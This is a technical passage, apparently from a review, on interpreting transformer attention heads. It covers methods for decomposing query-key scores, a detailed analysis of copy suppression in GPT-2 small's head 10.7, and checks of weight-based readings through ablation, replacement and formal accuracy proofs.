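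Their method needs SAEs for the residual stream at every layer. For a given prompt, head and pair of positions, it lists every term in the score by size and labels the features with short descriptions. The list includes the bias and error terms, so it adds up to the score. To decide which heads to examine, they calculate how much each head contributes to the link between a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer:

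a_s a_t (f_t^T W_OV f_s) A

where A is the head's attention weight. This is the OV half of the same analysis, because it measures how far the head turns one feature into another.

In one example, the prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The heads that copy the name seem to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The "Sally" in the prompt has the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" because other heads attend from it to "Aunt". In those heads, a "first name" feature in the query interacts with a "title before a name" feature in the key.

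To test this account, Kamath and colleagues changed the strength of the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally", but only where the copying heads calculate their attention. When they removed the feature there, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, because they needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads.

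Even a simple prompt can involve several interactions. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later "Aunt Mary", two pairs of features independently raise the score of "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features on both sides interact with each other. Interactions between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other are weak. The constant part of the query also interacts with features for names in general, which somewhat raises these heads' attention to any name.

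The method breaks down individual attention scores, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't directly explain the attention pattern, in which source positions compete for attention. They can calculate the terms at every source position, including negative ones, but have no automatic way to find the important reasons a head doesn't attend somewhere. A researcher who has chosen two positions could subtract one position's terms from the other's to break down the difference between their scores.

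Kamath and colleagues' multiple-choice example comes closest to doing this. Asked when World War II ended, the model must choose between (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The heads that select the answer respond to a "correct answer" feature in the keys. The constant part of the query is enough to produce some preference for this feature, and the preference is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened the feature on the tokens of answer B while strengthening it on those of A or C, and report that these experiments supported the mechanism. Unlike the Sally experiment, which changed only one source, this tests the margin between two competing sources.

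In these examples, they don't report how much of a typical score comes from the error terms. They also leave out positional information. For example, if several names with titles appeared, the head should presumably attend most to the most recent one, but they didn't test that.

### Contrastive covariances

A researcher who already has a feature in mind can look for it without a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from the query and key vectors a head computes. For each query q they choose a key k⁺ that matches it on the feature and a key k⁻ that doesn't, with everything else held equal on average. They then compute

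ΔC = E[q k⁺^T] − E[q k⁻^T]

where E is an average over many examples. Anything unrelated to the feature contributes equally to both averages and cancels.

Suppose the feature z is either 1 or −1, and it adds zu to the query and zv to the key. A matching pair contributes uv^T to the average and a mismatched pair contributes −uv^T, so ΔC = 2uv^T, which has rank one. Its singular value decomposition recovers the direction of u in query space and of v in key space. For a feature with several dimensions, the number of large singular values gives the rank. Lee and colleagues count how many singular values they need to reach 99% of the sum of the squared singular values.

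The trace of ΔC is the average of q · k⁺ minus the average of q · k⁻, which is the average score margin before division by √d_head. In the example, the trace is 2u · v. If u and v are perpendicular, the method still finds a rank-one feature, but that feature doesn't affect the score. A large singular value therefore shows that queries and keys both encode the feature, and an intervention is needed to show that the head uses it.

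Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small attention heads with 8 or 16 dimensions, trained to find the item that matched a query on two hidden variables. The method recovered the ranks of both variables unless the ranks added up to more than the head's dimensions, in which case the head compressed the variables into overlapping directions. Swapping the parts of two keys that encoded both variables moved all the attention from the original item to the new one.

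They then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. In one task, a head attends to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories had rank one. Swapping the keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved much more attention than swapping their components in a random five-dimensional subspace. It didn't move all of the attention, so the head must also use something else.

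In another task, the prompt places nine objects in labelled boxes and asks where one of them is. A head can find the right box by its place in the order or by the identity of the object. The order component usually had rank 2 or 3 and the identity component rank 9 or 10, so together they take up about a tenth of the head's 128 dimensions. Swapping either component moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect.

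For a single prompt, Lee and colleagues split the query into an order part, an identity part and a remainder:

q · k_j = q_order · k_j + q_identity · k_j + q_rest · k_j

Subtracting these terms for two boxes shows whether the correct box scores higher because of order, identity or something unexplained. The method can therefore explain the margin between two scores, and the choice of k⁺ and k⁻ already involves a comparison. In the plotted example, the unexplained part is visible and identity contributes more than order. The plot also reveals errors that the softmax could hide, such as a wrong box receiving some of the score for order. The paper gives no average for the unexplained share. Any overlap between the two subspaces counts towards order, because the method removes the order part first.

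### Separating the average from the specific

Part of a head's attention has little to do with the particular text. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) separates this part by calculating the mean activation at each position over a dataset. A crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but uses one set of features to rebuild activations at several layers, then describes only how the actual vector differs from that mean. If m is the mean and d the difference, the score splits into four terms (omitting biases, which the paper includes with the means):

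(m_i + d_i)^T W_QK (m_j + d_j) = m_i^T W_QK m_j + m_i^T W_QK d_j + d_i^T W_QK m_j + d_i^T W_QK d_j

| Query part | Key part | What the term captures | Can it favour one source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean | mean | preferences for certain positions, such as recent ones | yes |
| mean | specific | tokens that attract attention from any destination | yes |
| specific | mean | destinations that raise scores everywhere | usually very little |
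| specific | specific | combinations of a particular query and key | yes |

The paper found that the term with a specific query and a mean key is usually about the same for every source, so the softmax mostly cancels it. A head whose query picked out a particular position would be an exception. For the term where both the query and the key are specific, the paper expands d_i and d_j into crosscoder features, which gives the same kind of sum over pairs as before.

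The model was TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. The crosscoder had 1,536 features, with about 20 active per token in the standard set-up, so each attention score involves about 400 feature pairs. The paper plots the interactions between the active features at two positions in one example text. One pair interacts much more strongly than the others, which suggests that a few interactions might approximate the head's attention well. But one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

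The paper subtracts each row's mean before plotting the scores, so each entry shows how far a source's score is above or below the average for that destination. The difference between two entries in a row is the margin between those sources. The split shows whether that margin comes from position, from a token's tendency to attract attention regardless of the query, or from a match with the query.

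The formula uses reconstructed activations and leaves out the reconstruction error. The paper's main experiments concern MLP layers. In the first layer, the crosscoder's reconstructions recovered over 90% of the loss caused by removing the features, but in the last layer they recovered only 13%. The paper gives no such figure for attention scores and describes its work on them as unfinished.

### Splitting the weights

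Bushnaq and colleagues don't need a dictionary of activations, because they divide the query and key matrices themselves into rank-one pieces. Each piece c reads the residual stream along a direction V_c and writes along a direction U_c in query or key space. The score for a source at offset τ is then

Σ_c Σ_c′ (V_c · x_i) (U_c^T R_τ U_c′) (V_c′ · x_j)

Here c runs over query pieces and c′ over key pieces. The outer factors measure how active the query piece is at the destination and the key piece at the source. The middle factor measures how strongly the two pieces interact at the distance between those positions.

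In their four-layer model, one query piece is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems". Even when strongly active, it often has no effect on the output, because it only has an effect when there is a suitable key piece earlier in the text. It interacts mainly with two key pieces, one active on "it" and the other mainly on "there" but also on "here" and "it". Together, these pieces detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems", though a verb sometimes mistakenly attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The interaction is strongest in one head of layer 1 and weaker in another.

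The method could explain precisely why one source scores higher than another. The destination's factor V_c · x_i is the same for both sources, so each pair's contribution to the margin depends on how active the key piece is at each source and on the two distances. Subtracting one source's terms from the other's would show whether "it" scores higher than another word because it activates a different key piece or because it is closer. Bushnaq and colleagues also let readers remove a single pair from the sum and recalculate the attention.

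The pieces, plus a correction term for whatever they miss, add up to the original matrices, so the split is exact. It becomes approximate when a researcher keeps only a few pairs. In layer 1, most of the attention scores seem to involve at least one of two pieces that are almost always active, so a researcher may learn little about a particular text from the largest contributions.

### Changes in keys and queries

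Sometimes we want to know why an attention score changed between two runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can report interference with their own activations. A prompt lists ten tokens, and the researchers either add a concept vector to the residual stream at one of them or leave the model unchanged. The model must name the affected position or answer "none". Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B found the right position in 44–66% of the altered runs on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions.

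Zou and colleagues identified 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model that influence whether it reports a change. With 0 for the normal run and I for the altered one, the score at source t changes by

Δs_t = (Δk_t · q^I + k_t^0 · Δq) / √d_head

The Δk_t term comes from the change in the key, and the Δq term from the change in the query. The split is exact and needs no features, but it includes the joint effect, Δk_t · Δq, in the key term. Including it in the query term instead would be just as exact. If a one-dimensional key goes from 1 to 3 and the query from 1 to 2, their product rises by 5. This split assigns 4 to the key and 1 to the query, while the alternative assigns 2 to the key and 3 to the query. Zou and colleagues found that removing the key term lowered accuracy more than removing the query term in every model, but the key term includes the joint effect.

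To find out why models detect some concepts better than others, Zou and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split the changes in the keys at the ten relevant positions. The largest component accounted for 65–81% of the response, measured by its squared size. This component was 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for concepts the models located well as for those they located poorly, while the query's projection onto it was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. So the two groups of concepts differed more in how well the query lined up with the change than in the size of the change. Zou and colleagues didn't alter this alignment directly, so they haven't shown that it causes the difference in accuracy.

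For two sources t and u, the ratio of the attention weights changes by a factor of

exp(Δs_t − Δs_u)

The method can therefore show exactly how a margin changed and how much each singular component contributed, but not why one source scored higher than another in the normal run. Zou and colleagues report that the score at the relevant position rose by 1.76 to 5.31 times as much for the concepts that models located well. This result covers only one source, and the margin also depends on how scores changed at the others.

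### Dictionaries, errors and small terms

People or language models usually name a feature by interpreting the texts that activate it most. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* calls these interpretations subjective and often incomplete or inaccurate. Some features also respond to several unrelated things. If "name of an aunt or uncle" is a poor label, the explanation of the score is wrong even if the arithmetic is correct. Steering, as in the Sally example, shows that a direction matters, but not what its label should be.

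Lee and colleagues don't use a dictionary, but they have to know which features to look for, and they note that the features people define may not be the units the model uses. The small heads they study often split one variable into several independent parts. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that dictionaries of activations are hard to relate to the weights that do the computation. They decompose the weights instead, although the choice of pieces still depends on training.

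Reconstruction error is a bigger problem for margins than for scores. In the invented example, an error of up to 0.5 in each score is only about 10% of Mary's 4.8. But the errors at Mary and John could have opposite signs, making the margin wrong by as much as 1, two-thirds of its true value. Kamath and colleagues include the error as an explicit term, so a reader can at least see when it is large. They also chose SAEs on the residual stream because two alternatives accumulated so much error across layers that error terms dominated the results. With this choice, however, their links through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt they studied.

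A short list of terms can also look more complete than it is. Kamath and colleagues call even their two-interaction account of "Mary Sue" a dramatic oversimplification. Many small terms can outweigh a large one, particularly if they mostly favour the same source. Sorting terms by their contribution to the margin would help, but the list would still need testing.

Bushnaq and colleagues show how a weak test can mislead. Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after the text "The princess lost". When they kept only 150 pieces, selected from across the whole model, including its attention layers, the probability rose to 1.000. But when they searched for the most damaging way to partially remove the other pieces, it fell to 0.443. Some of those other pieces must therefore matter, even though the prediction looked perfect without them.

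## Both tests applied to one head: copy suppression in GPT-2 small

In the indirect object task, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small makes the right answer less likely (its negative copy score was 98%), and it was unclear why a trained model would have such a head. McDougall and colleagues wanted an explanation that holds on ordinary text, not just on this task. They tested the head's OV and QK paths across the whole vocabulary. To check their explanation, they then kept only the behaviour it described, deleted the rest and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

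### The claim

When McDougall, Conmy and Rushing removed head 10.7, they report in a post about the project, GPT-2 small wrongly continued "All's fair in love and" with "love". They call what the head normally does copy suppression, and it has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already occurs in the text, such as "love" after "and".
2. From "and", the head attends to the earlier "love".
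3. The head lowers the logit of "love".

Step 2 is a claim about the QK path, and step 3 is a claim about the OV path. According to step 1, the query must contain the model's current prediction. Lowering the probability of a wrong prediction makes every other token more probable, including the right one ("war").

They first looked for this behaviour in OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. The 5% of positions where the head helped most account for half of the loss it prevents. In a sample of these positions, 80% met three conditions: one of the model's ten most confident predictions just before the head was a token already in the text (the source token), this token was among the two the head attended to most, and it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They read these predictions with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway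 through the model. The sample doesn't cover positions where the head has little effect or increases the loss.

An OV table describes only the direct path to the logits, so they also checked whether that path matters for head 10.7. Ablating the direct path raised the average loss by about 0.010, compared with 0.0016 for ablating all the indirect paths together. About half of the indirect effect goes through head 11.10, which also does copy suppression and has less to suppress when 10.7 has already lowered a prediction.

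### What the head lowers

For the OV test, McDougall and colleagues computed the OV table with effective embeddings as the source vectors. If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, each token's own entry should be among the most negative in its column. The token's own entry is among the ten most negative of 50,257 for 84.70% of the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. For a random head, the first figure would be about 0.02%.

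Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that", "their" and "the". These matter less, since a model rarely has reason to predict "of" merely because it occurred earlier, so there is little copying to suppress.

The table assumes that the source vector contains only the token. To test whether the result holds in real text, the paper took every pair of positions in a sample of OpenWebText where the head's attention weight was above 10%, and computed what the head wrote from that source. In 78.24% of pairs, the source token was among the ten tokens that the head lowered most. This is close to the figure from the weights, but common words appear many times in text and only once in the vocabulary, so the two figures cover different mixes of tokens.

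The cutoff of ten matters because in 42% of pairs the source was among the ten most lowered tokens but was not the most lowered. If this is the same sample, the source was the most lowered token in only about 36% of pairs. In 90% of the 42%, however, the most lowered token was a close relative of the source, differing in capitalisation, a leading space, singular or plural form, or word ending. For example, the head suppresses "prison" after reading "prisons". It also suppresses "Berkeley" after reading "keley", a fragment the tokeniser produces when the word has no space before it.

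Related tokens have similar vectors, so any head that suppresses its source token would also suppress related tokens to some extent. McDougall and colleagues think this similarity doesn't fully explain the effect, because the average cosine similarity between the source and its relative was only 0.52 (identical directions would give 1). They speculate that the head suppresses a word together with its relatives. If so, the claim about the OV path is slightly wrong as first stated, but the broader suppression would make the head more useful, since a model that wrongly repeats a word may well repeat it in another form.

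### What the head attends to

An ordinary QK table has the wrong rows for this claim. Its row for "and" describes a query that contains the token "and", whereas copy suppression depends on what the model predicts after "and". Earlier layers raise the logit of "love" by adding something along the unembedding vector of "love" to the residual stream. The right table therefore has unembedding vectors on the destination side and effective embeddings on the source side:

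W_U W_QK E

where the columns of E are the effective embeddings. An entry is the attention score of a source token when the destination vector is purely a prediction of the row's token. In 95.72% of rows, the highest score belongs to the token that matches the prediction. That is a demanding result, because the matching token has to beat the entire vocabulary, and a real text contains at most 1,024 tokens for GPT-2. As a rank, though, it gives neither the score margin nor the attention weight.

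GPT-2's embeddings are tied, so the strong diagonal could instead come from matching similar vectors, which is how a duplicate-token head finds earlier copies of the current token.

McDougall and colleagues tested this with a baseline table that has effective embeddings on both sides. A head that matched current tokens should have an even stronger diagonal in this table, and head 10.7 has a weaker one. McDougall and colleagues give the median rank of the matching token in the published version of the study, along with the ranks for head 3.0, a duplicate-token head:

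| Head | Queries are unembedding vectors | Queries are raw or effective embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | 1 | 64 to 79 |
| 3.0 | about 1,900 | 2 |

The two heads show opposite patterns. A real duplicate-finding head fails the first table's test despite the tied embeddings, which is good evidence that the test detects a response to predictions. Most other heads fit neither pattern. The name movers' best median rank in any version of the table was 561.

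Head 10.7 also gives fairly high scores to copies of the current token. Their median rank of 79 out of 50,257 is in the top 0.2%, so the baseline doesn't entirely rule out token matching.

### Keeping only the claimed behaviour

The two tests show that the weights could carry out copy suppression, but not how much of what the head does is copy suppression. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues designed copy-suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which deletes everything the head writes directly to the logits except what the copy-suppression claim describes.

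The head's output at destination i is the sum of the vectors A_ij W_OV x_j over all sources j. CSPA restricts this sum in two ways.

**The OV restriction** takes what the head writes from each source token and keeps only the component along that token's unembedding vector, if that component is negative. If r is what the head writes from a source token and u is that token's unembedding vector scaled to length one, r becomes min(0, r · u) u. What the head writes from "love" can then do little except lower the logits of "love" and of tokens with similar unembedding vectors.

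**The QK restriction** ranks the source tokens by their next-token probability under the logit lens. It keeps the vectors from the top 5% and replaces the others with their averages. In a text with 200 possible sources, it would keep ten.

In the example, the model already predicts "love" at "and", so the QK restriction keeps the vector from "love", and the OV restriction keeps the part of that vector that suppresses "love". The vectors from "fair" and "in" become constants.

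To score the result, they compared the model's predictions before and after using the KL divergence. If p_t is the original probability of token t and q_t its probability after the ablation, then

D = Σ_t p_t log(p_t / q_t)

This is zero when the predictions are identical. They averaged D over OpenWebText for CSPA and for an ordinary mean ablation of the head's direct effect, and defined

effect kept = 1 − D_CSPA / D_mean

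If CSPA changes nothing, the score is 100%. If it does as much damage as removing the head, the score is 0%.

| Restriction | Effect kept |
|---|---|
| OV only | 81.1% |
| QK only | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Most of the loss comes from the OV restriction. Some of what is lost is probably the head's suppression of related words, because projecting onto the vector for "prisons" keeps only part of what the head does to "prison". CSPA keeps more of the head's effect where the head matters more, with 88.1% kept in the 1% of positions where removing the head changes the predictions most.

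### What the 76.9% measures

The paper's central claim is that copy suppression accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's role. This figure depends on the measure used, and the appendices report other measures.

KL divergence gives little weight to tokens that were already improbable. If removing a head raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 and leaves the others in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.0003, but the loss falls by 0.69 when that token comes next. CSPA is likely to delete such effects, because the QK restriction keeps only sources that are already probable under the model's predictions, and the deletion barely changes the KL score.

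McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using the loss instead of the KL divergence. CSPA kept 82% of the net change in loss but only 45% of the absolute change, a gap that can arise because changes in opposite directions cancel in the net figure. For example, if removing a head changes the loss by +3 at one position and −1 at another, and CSPA changes it by +1 and −0.8 at the same positions, CSPA keeps 90% of the net effect and 55% of the absolute effect. Cancellation is a concern for this head because it makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, although its average effect is beneficial.

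The lowest realistic score isn't zero either. Under the same restrictions, many other heads in layers 9 to 11 kept more than 50% of their effect, though none scored as high as head 10.7. This may be because the QK restriction spares exactly the tokens to which the KL divergence gives most weight. Compared with those heads, which aren't known for copy suppression, head 10.7's score of 76.9% still supports the claim, but less strongly than the number alone suggests.

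### What makes the head attend

The QK restriction is also weaker than it looks. It uses the model's predictions to decide which sources to keep, and for those sources it keeps the attention weights the head computed from its complete query. The 95.2% is therefore evidence that the sources that matter are mostly tokens the model already predicts, but not that the head attends to them because of the prediction as written along the unembedding vector.

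In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention itself. For each source token T, they computed the attention score using only the part of the destination's residual stream that lies along T's unembedding vector. With the OV path unchanged, this kept just 25% of the head's effect.

Many of the failures involved proper nouns and similar words. In a second version, they used the space spanned by the unembedding vectors of T and its relatives, and fitted a scaling factor and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. That raised the figure to 61% on text they hadn't used for fitting. But this version has about 100,000 fitted numbers, so it no longer relies on the model's weights alone.

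The indirect object task gives a clearer view of what the query contains. Here the name movers predict "Mary", and head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers it. McDougall and colleagues split the head's score margin,

q^T W_QK (x_IO − x_S1)

where q is the residual stream vector at the end of the sentence, into contributions from each earlier component. The largest came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on the query side and the first MLP on the key side, as the claim predicts. They then divided each name mover's contribution into a part along the unembedding vector of "Mary" and a part perpendicular to it. For both heads, the perpendicular part mattered slightly more.

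Two further results support the link from name movers to attention. In the weights, multiplying the name movers' OV matrices into head 10.7's QK matrix gave the copied name a median rank of 1 across 141 names, so when a name mover writes a name, head 10.7's score for that name is usually the highest. In the running model, replacing what the head receives from the name movers with outputs from sentences about unrelated names left its attention weights on the two names in the first clause differing by only 0.08 on average.

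Adding more of the "Mary" unembedding vector to the query also made the head attend more to "Mary". The unembedding vector therefore does affect attention, but the name movers also write something else that matters at least as much. McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents, and in their post they call this the project's main limitation. They had long believed that the unembedding vector was the main input to the query, because every experiment they had run was consistent with that, but the projection test changed their minds. They suggest that sparse autoencoders, which they didn't use, might identify the missing part.

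The effective embedding alone doesn't reproduce the head's attention on the key side either, though the gap is smaller there. The evidence is therefore stronger for the OV half of the claim than for the QK half, where the study describes well which tokens the head attends to but only partly explains why.

### Other models

The evidence from models other than GPT-2 small is more limited. McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most strongly lower the right answer's score in the indirect object task. In the Pythia models, which don't tie their embeddings, they found weaker examples of copy suppression.

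They also compared two behaviours across several families of models: lowering the logit of the indirect object's name, and anti-induction, in which a head lowers the logit of the token that induction would predict. Among heads that did both, the two effects were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 ranked highest on each. Copy suppression would explain this, because induction heads and name movers both predict a token that occurs earlier, and a later head suppresses that token regardless of the task. A researcher who studied only one task could easily have given the head a narrower role.

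In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, some heads suppress copying on ordinary text, but their effects are smaller. McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour among them. On the indirect object task, they found no clear division in Llama-2 between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it, so these models may solve the task differently. This evidence concerns the heads' effects on the logits, and the study does not explain the mechanism in larger models. No other head gave as clean a result as head 10.7 when its output was split along unembedding vectors.

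### Suppressing false statements

In a later study, Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". They found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the true answer, and called them factual recall heads. Increasing the heads' attention to the false word made true answers more common. This result fits copy suppression, in which the heads suppress any word the model is about to copy, but it also fits a rival account in which they suppress statements the model represents as false.

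The accounts lead to different predictions when the prompt contains a true statement. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* found that the heads then suppress the true word too, as copy suppression predicts. It also found that the heads' effects varied between categories of knowledge, which complicates the idea of a single role that is equally strong everywhere. The heads were more specialised in Pythia 6.9B, the larger of the study's two models.

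### Why such heads form

McDougall and colleagues offered three theories about why training produces heads like this, and called them speculative:

| Theory | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The head reduces overconfidence | Removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident |
| It corrects earlier heads that copy too readily | Without it, the model repeats "love" |
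| It cancels the tendency of tied embeddings to repeat the current token | The strongest examples are in models with tied embeddings, but Pythia has such heads too |

They proposed following these heads through training. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did so for the indirect object task in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, all three models prefer the wrong name. The 160-million-parameter model does worst after 2,000 of 143,000 steps, when it chooses the right name only 31.7% of the time, even though its general language modelling is still improving.

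They traced part of this preference to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. To check that these heads copy, they replaced only the heads' value vectors at the name's first mention with those for another name. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name in every model. Since the attention weights stayed the same, this tests only the OV path.

The head that most strongly suppresses the repeated name in the fully trained 160-million model is nearly inactive at this stage. It puts less than 1% of its attention on the second mention and hardly lowers the name's logit. The small effect on the logit is largely due to the low attention, so these figures don't show whether the head's OV path could already suppress names. Both the attention and the suppression grow as the model recovers. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the trained head's weights into the early models, this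 alone produced 35% to 68% of the improvement in the correct name's lead that full training produces.

The second theory predicts this order, with copying first and suppression later. The third theory can't apply to Pythia, whose embeddings are untied. Tigges and colleagues tracked the same kinds of head more coarsely and found that name movers and copy suppression heads emerge on about the same timescale, though the suppression heads develop at varying speeds. The first theory remains possible, because a head that corrects excessive copying would also make a model less overconfident.

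## Checking the reading of the weights against the running model

A test on the weights answers a conditional question: what would the head write if it attended to this token, and where would it attend if its input vectors looked like this? In the running model, the head may attend elsewhere, its inputs may contain other information, and other heads may do the same job. The right follow-up depends on which of the two tests the head passes:

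| OV test | QK test | What this suggests about the proposed role | Causal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | The head could play the role | Patch its direct path to the logits, then remove the head and let later heads respond |
| passes | fails | It would write the right thing but attends elsewhere, or its query or keys depend on earlier heads | Recompute the scores with the running model's vectors, and patch what earlier heads add to the query and keys |
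| fails | passes | It suppresses what it reads, or it writes for later heads instead of the logits | Repeat the OV test with the sign reversed, and patch its path to each later head |
| fails | fails | It has a different role, or the token vectors are a poor stand-in for its real inputs | Repeat both tests on real inputs, and ablate the head to see whether it matters at all |

GPT-2 small has examples of the first three rows. The name movers pass both tests if the query includes the output of the S-inhibition heads. With only the token "to" as the query, they would fall into the second row with head 10.2, which copies names but actually attends about equally to both names. Head 10.7 is in the third row if it is proposed as a name mover, because it attends to the correct name but lowers that name's logit. A previous-token head whose output an induction head uses is also in the third row, since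 its OV table doesn't have to look like copying.

### A copying layer that fails the table test

The last row can be a false alarm. In *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, Bhargav and Gu (2024) trained a three-layer transformer to continue sequences of 40-dimensional vectors. Every sequence follows the rule a_n = c a_{n−1} + d, but the multiplier c and the vector d differ between sequences, so the model has to infer them from earlier terms. The model's mean squared error was 0.0001 on sequences whose longest vector has a length between 1 and 2.

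Seven of the eight heads in the first layer attend to the previous term. The layer roughly copies the vectors it actually receives, although the sum of its OV matrices doesn't look like copying. When Bhargav and Gu applied the OV matrices to real residual stream vectors and plotted each output coordinate against the matching input coordinate, the points lay close to a line with a slope of 2.1 to 2.5. The line accounted for 83% of the variance, compared with about 60% for random vectors.

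They explain the mismatch by reporting that 84% of the output's length lies outside the subspace that the embedding uses. This is hard to reconcile with the first result. If a line accounts for 83% of the variance, only about 41% of the output's length (the square root of 0.17) can point in directions other than the input's. Unless the two measurements used different vectors, the inputs must also lie largely outside the embedding's subspace, perhaps because of their position vectors. In that case, some of what these heads copy is position rather than the sequence's terms.

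### Replacing a path with its claimed function

A stricter check is to replace a head's matrix with one that performs only the described computation, then see whether the model still works. The ablation of head 10.7 that kept only copy suppression was a partial test of this kind.

Bhargav and Gu did this for the QK path in their model's third layer, where the QK matrices look like the identity matrix and the OV matrices like its negative. With an identity QK matrix, the attention score is the dot product of the two vectors, so a head attends to sources that resemble the destination. The OV matrices then subtract those sources. They propose that the first layer overestimates the next term and the third layer corrects it. This fits the attention patterns. In sequences that alternate in sign, every second term resembles the destination, and the third layer's attention forms a checkerboard.

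A head with 64 dimensions can't compute the full identity on this model's 128-dimensional vectors, so they filled W_Q with random numbers and chose W_K so that W_Q^T W_K became a projection, which keeps a vector's component in a random 64-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. With this replacement in five of the eight heads, the error was still 0.0001.

The substitute is crude because it halves the dot product between two vectors on average, and the random choice of subspace adds noise. The unchanged error therefore fits the claim that these heads compare vectors for similarity, but it would also fit a model in which it hardly matters where these five heads attend. Replacing W_QK with zeros, which spreads attention evenly, would help tell the two apart, but the paper reports no such control. Rounding also limits the result, because 0.0001 could mean anything from 0.00005 to 0.00015,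 so the error could have nearly tripled unnoticed. The same caution applies to the second layer, where mean ablation of the heads raised the error from 0.0001 to 0.0002. Bhargav and Gu treat this as a small change, although the error may have doubled.

### Proving accuracy from the tables

Replacement tests cover only the inputs that someone runs. Gross and colleagues used the QK and OV tables to prove how accurate their small models are on every possible input. Their 151 one-layer models output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The proof has to assume the worst case for anything their reading of the weights leaves unexplained, which they compare to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to the most damaging values possible.

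The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. A shorter one uses the structure of the head. Let w_j be the exponential of source j's attention score (after division by √d_head). Let m_j be the logit margin of the largest number over some rival when the head attends only to source j, and let d be the margin that comes directly from the last number's own vector, without passing through the head. The largest number's lead is

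d + Σ_j w_j m_j / Σ_j w_j

Multiplying by Σ_j w_j, which is positive, doesn't change the sign and gives

Σ_j w_j (d + m_j)

This is a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. Suppose the sequence contains the largest number, the last number and two others, a and b. Its sum is the average of the sums for two simpler sequences, one with a twice and no b, and one with b twice and no a. If the largest number wins in both simpler sequences, it must also win in the original. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three distinct numbers, and there are at most 64³, or about 262,000, ways to choose those three. (The formulas here ignore position. The actual proof handles it by assuming the worst order.)

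Shorter proofs use more of the interpretation. The QK table shows that attention rises steeply with the size of the source number and hardly depends on the destination. Numbers far below the maximum therefore get little attention, and a proof can treat them as a group, assuming the worst OV entries found in the group. The table gives the average guarantee across the 151 models and the approximate number of arithmetic operations:

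| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also group the small numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Group them, with a low-rank QK table | 67.5% | 4 million |
| Group them, with a low-rank QK table and direct path | 61.0% | 2 million |
| Group them, without correcting for mismatched worst cases | 34.9% | 2 million |

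The correction in the last row reduces the error from taking worst cases separately. For example, one part of the lead might be 0 for one number and 10 for another, while a second part is 10 for the first number and 0 for the other. The total is always 10, but adding the separate minimums gives 0. Moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums removes most of this error, and it raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

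The models' real accuracy is 99.92% in every row, so the lower guarantees come from the proofs. Some of the gap between guarantee and accuracy depends on how well the interpretation fits the model. Among proofs that treat the QK table as a single rank-one component, the guarantee was higher for models whose tables were closer to rank one. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using such bounds to grade an interpretation.

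No comparable shortcut was found for the OV table. Its diagonal entries are about 22 higher than the average off-diagonal entry, so the head clearly copies. But the table is 64 by 64 and passes through only 32 dimensions, so it can't be exactly diagonal, and the proofs still require computing it in full to bound its errors.

The rank-one version of the whole QK table is accurate. But when they simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up across a network. That would be a serious obstacle in a language model, which has many layers, MLPs and layer normalisation, unlike these one-layer models.

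### Backup heads

In language models, researchers mostly rely on ablation, and the results can seem to contradict the weights. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the correct name's average lead fell by only about 5% (roughly 0.2 out of 3.56), even though path patching the same heads had sharply reduced it.

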